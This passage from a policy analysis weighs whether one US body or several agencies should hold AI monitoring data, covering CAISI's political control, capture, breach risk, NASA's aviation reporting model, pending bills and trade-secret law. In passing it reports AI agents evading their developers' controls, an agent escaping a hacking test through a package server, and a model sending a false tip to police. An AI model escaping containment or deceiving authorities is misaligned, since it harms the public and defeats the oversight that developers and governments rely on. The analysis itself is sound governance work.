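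The estimate was also a false alarm, whereas Landau's case is mainly about missed warnings. In a false alarm, a second opinion helps only if decision-makers treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the public version of the estimate left out the dissents by State, Energy and the Air Force and used phrases such as "most analysts believe" where agencies had disagreed. The public version also presented as fact the assessment that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. Only officials with access to the classified text could read the objections.

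A single intelligence agency would have had the same poor sources and probably reached the majority's conclusion. It might have employed people like the State Department's analysts, but their objections might not have gone beyond an internal meeting. A government that chooses one AI body could reduce this risk by giving specialists the right to send written dissents, unedited, to ministers and legislators. The WMD Commission wanted elements of both models. It called for a "truly integrated" intelligence community under a strong director, but its report also has a section on encouraging diverse and independent analysis.

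### Political control

CAISI's treatment in 2026 shows how easily a government can control a small technical body. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Some officials thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since then.

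In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies, but outsiders could no longer read the results. In August, Congress began asking about the halt. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which did not name the two former officials.

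The administration has given only general reasons. In June, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described its AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort" and said that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. The halt came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, when officials were setting up classified tests of models' hacking skills. Some of those results could reasonably be kept secret, since a detailed account of what a model can break into could help attackers. ABC News reported that some people think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

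The security argument would justify withholding particular findings, but the order stopped all of CAISI's public assessments. CAISI had published evaluations of Chinese models and reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible because outside researchers and companies build on its work. Budd also pointed out that the executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the new assessments with developers and researchers.

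Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The Associated Press reported no case of an altered finding. But if CAISI were the only body with the data, outsiders would have no other results to check its findings against, so an altered finding would be very hard to detect. A president could also use the only store of data to punish a developer.

Several agencies under the same president might not have done much better, because they have, in Landau's terms, a shared cause of failure. The president chooses the treasury secretary and can replace the heads of the NSA and CISA, so a determined White House could give all of them the order it gave CAISI.

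Having several agencies hold the data would give some protection against officials below the president. Cairncross could restrain CAISI, a small unit with no statute of its own, but would have had more trouble silencing the Treasury, whose secretary sits in the cabinet. Congress might also notice more. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), argues that overlapping federal programmes exist largely because congressional committees protect and expand their own jurisdictions. If several agencies hold monitoring data, several committees have a reason to ask what happened to it.

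That protection is expensive and somewhat accidental. Doran cites an official count of 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality, and committees did not create them as independent checks on one another. Congress could easily produce the same kind of overlap in AI, with several agencies asking developers for similar data but none assigned to challenge the others' conclusions.

Bodies that answer to different superiors offer a better check. While CAISI was silent, developers' safety documents listed weaknesses that Britain's AI Security Institute had found. California's attorney general, who does not answer to the president either, sued OpenAI over its agents' escapes.

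A legislature can give a single body some of this independence by law. It could fix the director's term, require the body to send its findings to legislators, and let officials withhold a result only for a stated reason. CAISI had none of these protections, and it was never the sole holder of federal AI data. What happened to it is therefore stronger evidence against leaving a body without a statute than against relying on a single body. But even under a good statute, a government can pressure the body's leader, and the damage is greater if no other official has the data.

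### Capture by industry

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee, which is known as capture. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) suggest that centralisation may make capture easier, because lobbyists have only one institution to influence. They are writing about international organisations, and cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, but their reasoning also applies to a national government that relies on one body.

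Cihon and colleagues also argue, in favor of a single body, that powerful companies can afford to send people to every forum while smaller groups cannot. A charity with two policy staff, for example, might keep up with one agency but not four. Splitting the work could therefore weaken the groups that push back against developers.

Voluntary reporting is also a problem for the divided model. If developers can choose which agency to work with, they can favour the one that asks the fewest questions, and agencies that want access have a reason to be accommodating. OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger CAISI, arguing that it can run sophisticated tests and already has relationships with the leading companies. This may be good advice, and it doesn't show that OpenAI has captured CAISI. But any body that needs developers' consent for access, whether it works alone or alongside others, will hesitate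 to publish findings that could end the arrangement. A legal power to demand the data would do more to prevent this than changing the number of agencies.

Cihon and colleagues also worry that central institutions are brittle, meaning that the features that make them stable can stop them adapting. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. A central body may also survive while doing its job badly, and block better alternatives. A decentralised system would fail as completely only if all its parts failed at the same time.

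AI monitoring has already had to change quickly. Biden's 2023 reporting threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. If a single body had built its forms, staffing and legal powers around that threshold, the government could have missed important models until someone rewrote the rules. If several agencies had been collecting data, one might still have found those models through test results or usage figures.

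But Cihon and colleagues do not think brittleness is inevitable. They suggest regular renegotiation, rules based on broad principles, and sunset clauses, which end an arrangement on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A national legislature can use these tools more easily than an international organisation, which may need the consent of dozens of governments. The legislature could, for instance, let the AI body change the reporting thresholds and require a review of the body's mandate every two years.

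### Gaps in expertise

A model that helps someone hack a power station calls for different specialists from one that helps someone make a biological virus. Uren notes that no single agency has all of these specialists.

The gap matters most when a body decides what to look for. Executive Order 14409 defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities, so biologists might never see a model that is dangerous only in their field. A single body led by biologists might likewise overlook a model that is dangerous only for its cyber capabilities.

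The government has already tried bringing the specialists together. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. The first members came from the Pentagon, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to jointly develop tests and assess risks in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber defence and critical infrastructure.

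TRAINS is a good answer to the claim that one body cannot cover every field, because experts can stay in their own laboratories, where they have colleagues and classified facilities, and still examine the same model. A single body or a lead agency could hold the data and invite them in. The need for expertise is therefore an argument against having a single body do all the analysis with its own staff, but not by itself against concentrating the data.

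A task force's power is limited by its chair's position in government. Its members answer to their own departments, which can recall them when other work becomes urgent. Hindustan Times reported that a June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security and AI named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. If a single body holds the data, specialists also need a guaranteed right to see it, because the body's own staff may not know which reports a virologist would want.

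No government department has long experience of AI agents that evade their developers' controls. For now, much of that expertise is in AI companies and a few outside groups such as METR. A government would face this gap whether it relied on one body or several, although a central team could learn faster than separate agencies that each see a few cases.

### A single target for thieves

The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat information in federal systems could attract attackers, and two earlier breaches illustrate this risk.

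In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen records from its background checks on about 21.5 million people. The records covered relatives, foreign contacts and money troubles, and the hackers also took about 5.6 million people's fingerprints. The office ran background checks for much of the government, so a break-in at one agency exposed people who worked at many others.

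The second breach, in January 2024, was at CISA, which advises the country on computer security. An intruder got into its Chemical Security Assessment Tool through a flaw in a remote-access product made by Ivanti. Chemical plants had used the tool to send the government lists of their dangerous chemicals, assessments of their weaknesses and plans for protecting their sites. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had removed any of this information, but warned companies that the intruder might have accessed it. The law that let CISA require companies to submit these files had expired six months earlier, but CISA still held them.

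Like the chemical files, a store of data on developers' security arrangements would show an attacker where the defences are weak. The earlier comparison of one store with three can be repeated with four agencies, assuming each store has an independent 2% chance of a breach every year.

| How the government keeps the data | Chance that some data leaks in a year | Chance that all of it leaks in a year | Average share lost in a year |
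|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Four full copies | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Four separate quarters | 7.8% | About 1 in 6 million | 2% |

The difference in leak risk between one copy and four grows with time. Over ten years, a single copy has about an 18% chance of leaking, while the chance that at least one of four copies leaks is about 55%.

Suppose a single store and each of four smaller stores have a 2% chance of being breached each year. Splitting the data equally among the four doesn't change the average amount stolen, but a thief may learn much more from the complete collection than from its parts, for example by combining one developer's security plan with the location of its computers and the date of its next training run. If the harm grows with the square of the share stolen, stealing a quarter of the data does a sixteenth of the harm of stealing all of it. With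 four stores, the average yearly harm is then about 0.5% of the harm from losing everything, compared with 2% for a single store. The single store would have to cut its chance of a breach to about 0.5% a year to do equally well.

That might be possible if the government spent the money for four sets of defences on a single set. The quarters may also be less independent than assumed in the table. Many organisations used the Ivanti product through which the intruder got into CISA, and four agencies that all relied on it could have lost their quarters to the same attack. Separate storage protects the data only if the agencies also use different software and staff accounts, and if no agency holds a developer's complete file.

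## Should the body be a technical institute, a regulator or an intelligence service?

The effects of giving one body all the monitoring data depend on which body gets it. The NSA could compare a developer's report with what it knows about foreign hackers, but might never publish the result. A regulator could fine a developer for leaving something out, so the developer's lawyers would read every report before it was sent. A technical institute such as CAISI can't make that comparison or issue fines, but developers have less reason to be guarded with it. A fourth option is a neutral third party that collects reports about an industry it doesn't regulate, as NASA does for American aviation.

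| | Technical institute | Regulator | Intelligence service | Neutral third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand data | Usually none | Strong, within its statute | Weak over domestic companies without a new law | Usually none, though accident investigators may have it |
| Use of classified information | Possible with cleared staff | Possible, but rarely central to its work | Strong | Usually weak |
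| Developers' candour | Fairly good while reports carry no penalty | Poor beyond what the law requires | Mixed: it keeps secrets well but may want to exploit flaws | Good, if developers trust the protections |
| Freedom to publish | Good on paper, but superiors can stop it | Good, except during investigations | Poor | Good once it has removed names |
| Conflicts with other missions | Its parent department may promote the industry | Reports may expose its own failures | It uses AI and software flaws for spying | Few, though it depends on whoever funds it |
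| Limits on domestic work | Few | Few, within its statute | Many | Few |

A statute can change most of these tendencies. A technical institute can also rely on the powers of another office in its department. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, trace Biden's reporting duty to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which also allows subpoenas. A 2012 executive order delegated these powers to the Commerce Department, whose export control bureau mostly uses them to survey defence suppliers. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, the bureau had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. In principle, the bureau could demand the data and CAISI could analyse it. But Congress renews the Act for only a few years at a time, and Bullock and colleagues think a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would need new legislation.

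### The case for and against an intelligence service

American intelligence agencies work under rules that don't apply to other agencies. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police and subpoena powers. Executive Order 12333 restricts how all the intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about "United States persons", a term that includes American companies. The order allows collection with consent, so a developer can volunteer its test results to the NSA, but the NSA has no general power to require a developer to provide them.

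The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would change that. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have thirty days, or sixty with an extension, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, unless the government missed its deadline.

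Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good reason to use cleared officials, but CAISI could employ or borrow them instead of relying on the NSA. The bill would also turn an intelligence service into something close to a regulator. Developers would then have reason to be careful about what they told the NSA, because it could delay a release and might have its own uses for the information.

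The second worry has a precedent in the NSA, which breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so an unpatched flaw can be valuable to it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, spread using EternalBlue, a stolen hacking tool that security researchers widely attribute to the NSA. The tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly known about for years before Microsoft fixed it. An agency with both roles would have mixed motives if it learned that an AI model had found a similar flaw.

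The legal limits and mixed motives support Uren's view that intelligence agencies should help assess models but not control the process. These objections apply less to classified hacking tests, which Executive Order 14409 already assigns to the NSA.

### What nine industries suggest

The best evidence on regulators comes from industries that have collected incident reports for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, reviews nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim identified seven features of reporting systems from earlier research, including a system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, whether the law requires them and what the recipient does next. They then classified reporting systems from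 each industry by these features and looked for common practices.

Wei and Heim found few reporting systems that both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because the two purposes call for opposite designs. Someone who expects a fine has little reason to report a mistake voluntarily. Regulators usually receive the reports that companies must file by law, while other agencies tend to run schemes that promise not to punish. Regulators may prefer not to hear about some incidents, because a long list can make the regulator look bad.

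Mandatory reporting does work for serious events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database of medical device problems are mandatory reports from manufacturers. They also cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But companies tend to report only what the wording of the law requires. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

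Wei and Heim conclude that a government with both purposes may need more than one reporting system. It could run two systems inside one organisation, but developers would have to believe that the unit collecting reports of their failures shared nothing with the unit issuing fines.

Their evidence is limited because they chose which systems to examine, looked only at the United States and concentrated on safety rather than security, whereas an escape like the one that hit Hugging Face involves both. Regulators also run most of the compulsory schemes, so their comparison can't fully separate the effect of who receives the information from the effect of compulsion. Aviation is a cleaner test because the same voluntary scheme moved from a regulator to another agency.

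### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no regular way to pass such a warning to other airlines.

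In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national programme for pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards and mistakes in return for some immunity from discipline. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA soon accepted that its enforcement role would discourage honest reports, and asked NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power over licences, to receive them instead. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

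To protect people who file reports, NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database, and returns the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not normally fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided the pilot reported within ten days, acted inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years.

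By 2023 the programme had received more than two million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year since 1975. Wei and Heim note that it regularly identifies hazards and has turned up information that no other source had. Pilots have a reason to file besides trust in NASA, because a report gives them some protection against losing their licence. Wei and Heim attribute the programme's success partly to the FAA's decision to consult airlines, pilots and others early in the design.

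The railways later copied the arrangement with much less success. NASA also runs their confidential scheme for reporting near misses, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it did little good. NASA received the reports in both industries, so a neutral recipient is not enough. People also need something to gain from reporting, and evidence that somebody uses what they send.

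### When there are only a few developers

Anonymous reporting would hide an AI developer's identity less well than a pilot's, because there are far fewer developers. More than 800,000 people hold American pilot's certificates, so if each detail in a report ruled out half the remaining candidates, a reader would need about twenty details to identify one pilot. With five large developers, three details would be enough. In practice, one might be enough. Once the Hugging Face breach was public, a report that an agent had escaped from a hacking test through a software package server would have identified OpenAI.

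Removing the company's name therefore gives a developer little protection. Limits on how a report is used can still help, because they work even when everyone knows who sent it. A safe harbour of the kind Kara recommends could follow aviation's model, with immunity for near misses that a developer reports promptly and exceptions that let officials act on serious harm or a deliberate cover-up.

Anonymity could do more for employees. Most aviation reports come from individuals, and the closest equivalent in AI is an engineer who sees something alarming in a test. A large developer has thousands of staff, but only a handful may have worked on that test. Unlike a pilot, an AI researcher has no government licence to lose, so immunity from the regulator would be worth little without protection from the employer. Trade unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but Wei and Heim point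 out that AI companies have almost no unions.

They also doubt that AI companies would cooperate as airlines did. Developers compete hard and are reluctant to share the details others would need in order to learn from an incident. An AI agency as close to developers as the FAA is to airlines might seem captured by the industry. Harm from general-purpose AI can appear in a hospital, a bank or a school, so many of the people with something to report will not work for a developer.

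NASA's scheme operates alongside the regulator, the FAA, to which airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions. A third agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can subpoena evidence and publish its findings, but it cannot fine anyone. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to take part because the board has no regulatory power and is open to outside experts. An AI equivalent would suit an industry with few developers, because it could investigate each serious incident in depth and would not need to hide the company's name.

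Such an investigator needs to be independent of the agencies it may have to examine. Congress separated the transportation board from the Department of Transportation in the mid-1970s for this reason. A current bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would instead place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board's findings would not make anyone legally liable, which should encourage candour, but it would find it awkward to conclude that CISA had ignored a warning. Formal independence also has limits, since President Trump removed a member of the transportation board in 2025.

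### Keep CAISI at NIST or move it?

Members of Congress have proposed most of these designs. Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind several of the bills, wants to make CAISI permanent because he thinks it unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". In January he told a hearing that CAISI's tests would help existing regulators in their own industries, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should write CAISI into law but wanted it to focus on standards, which he considers NIST's strength.

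Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would keep CAISI at NIST as a strictly technical institute. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) denies it any regulatory or enforcement power. Developers could agree to classified or unclassified tests, and no federal, state or local government could use information they shared with CAISI to regulate the activity it concerned. Unlike the protection for pilots, this clause has no exception for serious accidents.

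The bill would do less for CAISI's independence. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, but would have no fixed term and no duty to publish evaluations. The White House could probably repeat the publication halt of June 2026. The commerce secretary would be allowed, but not required, to study whether to move CAISI, and the study would consider only places within the Commerce Department.

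The committee mainly discussed money when it approved the bill. Obernolte called his own figure of $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of fifteen technical experts whom CAISI could hire outside the normal rules. The committee did add one duty relevant to monitoring, which would require CAISI to assess trends in AI that carries out AI research, according to House Science Committee records.

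The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would take CAISI out of NIST and put it directly under the commerce secretary. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would let CAISI charge large developers fees on top of its $100 million a year. CAISI would also receive compulsory incident reports and license the private organisations that audit developers. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that state attorneys general could choose to receive the same non-public information and enforce the rules, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

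This version of CAISI would have much better information, but it would try to serve both purposes that Wei and Heim rarely found together. The draft contains the same ban on using developers' information to regulate them, yet CAISI would refer problems that auditors found to the attorney general. The ban presumably would not cover auditors' reports. A cautious developer might still tell CAISI less during voluntary tests, in case something it said led an auditor to ask questions.

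Either bill would leave CAISI in the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business. Transformer notes that this mission could conflict with safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* cites the same mission as a reason to build expertise at Commerce, because the department also handles AI standards and export controls, and buyers abroad want evidence that American models are reliable. Both points seem right. The conflict would matter most if CAISI found a serious flaw in a model that the department was helping to sell.

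The Federation would keep CAISI and add a national laboratory at arm's length from it. Commerce would fund the laboratory and set its goals, while an outside organisation ran it, much as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The laboratory would mainly help with hiring. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers five times as much or more. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service and would let researchers publish freely. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and recent similar laboratories took about eighteen months to set up. It would have no power to demand data, and it would depend on Commerce for money, so it would be less neutral than NASA is towards airlines.

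### Energy, State, Defense or Homeland Security

Some lawmakers on the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to another department, according to Transformer's sources. The Energy Department has the strongest technical case because it has weapons laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The agreement is also a drawback, since the department would be testing its own partners' products. The State Department knows how to negotiate with other governments, which would help if countries began to exchange monitoring data, but it has little experience of testing software. The Defense Department understands military uses and can handle secrets, but it also buys AI, so a developer in a contract dispute with the department might worry about what its testers would do with the developer's data.

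Other bills would send incident reports to still more agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to Homeland Security within fifteen days and let the department order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, stolen model weights or attempts to evade human oversight. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* says Commerce could share the reports with intelligence agencies. A third bill would have NIST run a voluntary database of AI flaws.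 If Congress passed all three without reconciling them, it would create the same overlap in reporting that companies already complain about in cybersecurity.

| Proposal | Main home for the data or testing | Type of body | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, within NIST | Technical institute | Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June; no House vote found |
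| Great American AI Act | CAISI, directly under the commerce secretary | Institute with some regulatory duties | Discussion draft, since split into eleven bills |
| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary; the commerce secretary could suspend models | Regulator | Introduced on 23 July; in committee |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under rules written by Commerce | Intelligence service with power to delay releases | Introduced on 10 November; in committee |
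| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Regulator | Introduced on 23 July; in committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Regulator | Introduced in September; not passed |

The FRONTIER Act contains the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan divided their 269-page draft because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight committees. In September Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

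### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a new cabinet department to regulate AI. It would ban superintelligent AI, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until the department was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

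A department of this kind would not have to promote AI exports, and its head would have a cabinet secretary's protection from White House aides. The pause would also give developers a powerful reason to supply what the department needed for its reviews. But because the department would decide whether they could resume work, developers would also have a strong incentive to present the evidence favourably. The department would need its own tests, or an independent investigator, to catch what they left out.

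A Department of Artificial Intelligence would also take time to build. The Department of Homeland Security, the newest cabinet department, opened in 2003 by absorbing all or part of 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have few experienced teams to absorb, and taking CAISI's staff would weaken the office that tests models now. The president could still dismiss a secretary who published unwelcome findings. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes an independent AI safety agency instead, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an agency's leaders could have more protection from dismissal, if the law allowed it.

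Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes some kind of regulator more likely. Trump could still veto a new department, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. A bill making CAISI permanent would be easier to enact, since Kratsios has already supported the idea on the administration's behalf and every committee member who voted on Obernolte's version was in favour.

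## What do developers stand to lose by handing over data?

Whichever body Congress chooses to hold the data, rivals might use it to learn how developers train their models, and plaintiffs might find evidence of carelessness in it. The body might also be a customer in a contract dispute with the developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic in early 2026. American law protects developers fairly well against officials who publish their secrets, but much less against officials who keep the data confidential and use it against them.

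### Which data carries which risk

Much monitoring data qualifies as a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Developers who hand over this data risk exposing it to rivals. An incident report may also lead to a lawsuit against the developer, even if it contains nothing a rival wants.

| Monitoring data | What it could cost the developer | Who might use it |
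|---|---|---|
| Notices of large training runs | Early warning of the next model and its timing | Rivals, investors |
| Test results | Grounds to delay or restrict a release | Regulators, export control officials |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Evidence of what the company knew and when | Plaintiffs, prosecutors, investors |
| Security arrangements | A guide to weak points, and evidence of neglect after a theft | Thieves, plaintiffs |
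| Aggregate usage figures | Signs of which products are growing or failing | Rivals, investors |
| AI used inside the companies | Methods that speed up research | Rivals |

Incident reports carry the greatest legal risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, a date only the company could have supplied, and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

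Disclosing incidents can also lead to new rules. Anthropic itself told the government that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Clayton later cited the applications on television, and within days of the disclosure the Super Intelligence Force said developers must report such incidents immediately.

The effect of leaks on investors became a bigger concern in October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. A leaked incident report could move a listed company's share price, and an official who read the report before it became public could profit by trading on it. The STOCK Act of 2012 forbids federal employees to trade on non-public information from their jobs, but each additional recipient of the data adds people who might break that rule.

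The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) sees similar risks in the June executive order. Developers that share an unreleased model may expose intellectual property, and the order left the details of its protections to be negotiated later. The "trusted partners" that get early access could also gain an advantage over competitors. A foreign developer might face problems in its home country if it submitted a model to the NSA.

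### What the law keeps secret

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison. A company cannot sue under the Act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information unlawfully. The Act does not bind state officials. It also permits disclosures that another law authorises, so it may do little to stop one federal agency from passing data to another for official work.

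Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the law's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

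A developer's unpublished test results would probably qualify for the exemption if the agency promised in writing to keep them private. But the exemption only lets agencies refuse requests from the public. Agencies can't use it to withhold records from Congress, and a litigant may still obtain the records through a subpoena.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered when the government must pay for revealing a trade secret. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides, and the law let the agency publish some of it and use it to assess other companies' products. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, which the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take without fair payment. Whether a disclosure was a taking depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

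Before October 1972 the pesticide law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted then. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed protection for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After a 1978 amendment, companies knew in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after that, because it had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products. Where it did have a claim, it could seek payment afterwards but could not block the disclosure.

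Congress therefore has good reason to decide who will see AI developers' data before anyone collects it. If a law lists the agencies, a developer will struggle to argue later that sharing the data among them took its property. The developer has a better case if one agency promises to keep the data to itself and the government then widens access. But advance notice may not always be enough to defeat such a claim. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit ingredient lists that the state could publish. The lead opinion did not accept that permission to sell cigarettes in the state was a fair exchange for the companies' secrets.

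California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments from the state's public records law. Developers can redact trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish, but they have to describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing an incident report to another body, but they may still send it.

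Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings. Neither the California law nor the European one stops officials from using a developer's report to enforce that law's requirements.

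### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

The main recent court test of these arguments concerns AB 2013, a California law that has required developers since January 2026 to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) considers the law modest but the case worth following for its constitutional arguments.

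According to an article reposted by SoylentNews, xAI claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, were trade secrets. It argued that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset it lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law while the case continued, according to CNA's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law*. He found that xAI had relied on "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals" and had not shown that the law required it to reveal any trade secret.

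xAI did establish its right to sue, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which made xAI's fears less convincing. It also identifies a stronger argument for xAI. The law covers systems that developers released before it existed, so they had no notice of the duty when they built them. This is close to the reasoning in *Monsanto*, although the government in that case already held the data.

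The case is now before a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports disclosure. A win for xAI would not necessarily threaten confidential reporting, because a secret can keep its value if only a few officials see it. If xAI loses because its claims are too vague, another developer could bring a more specific claim.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers companies broader protection, but only for certain information about cyber threats and defences. Companies that share it with the government or each other get limits on liability, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests and protection for legally privileged material, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of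 2015 Lapses* (2025) also lists antitrust protection and limits on regulators' use of the information.

The law was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) records two earlier lapses, one from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and another of several days after 30 January 2026. During the first, officials and industry executives warned that the government might be receiving less information, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2025).

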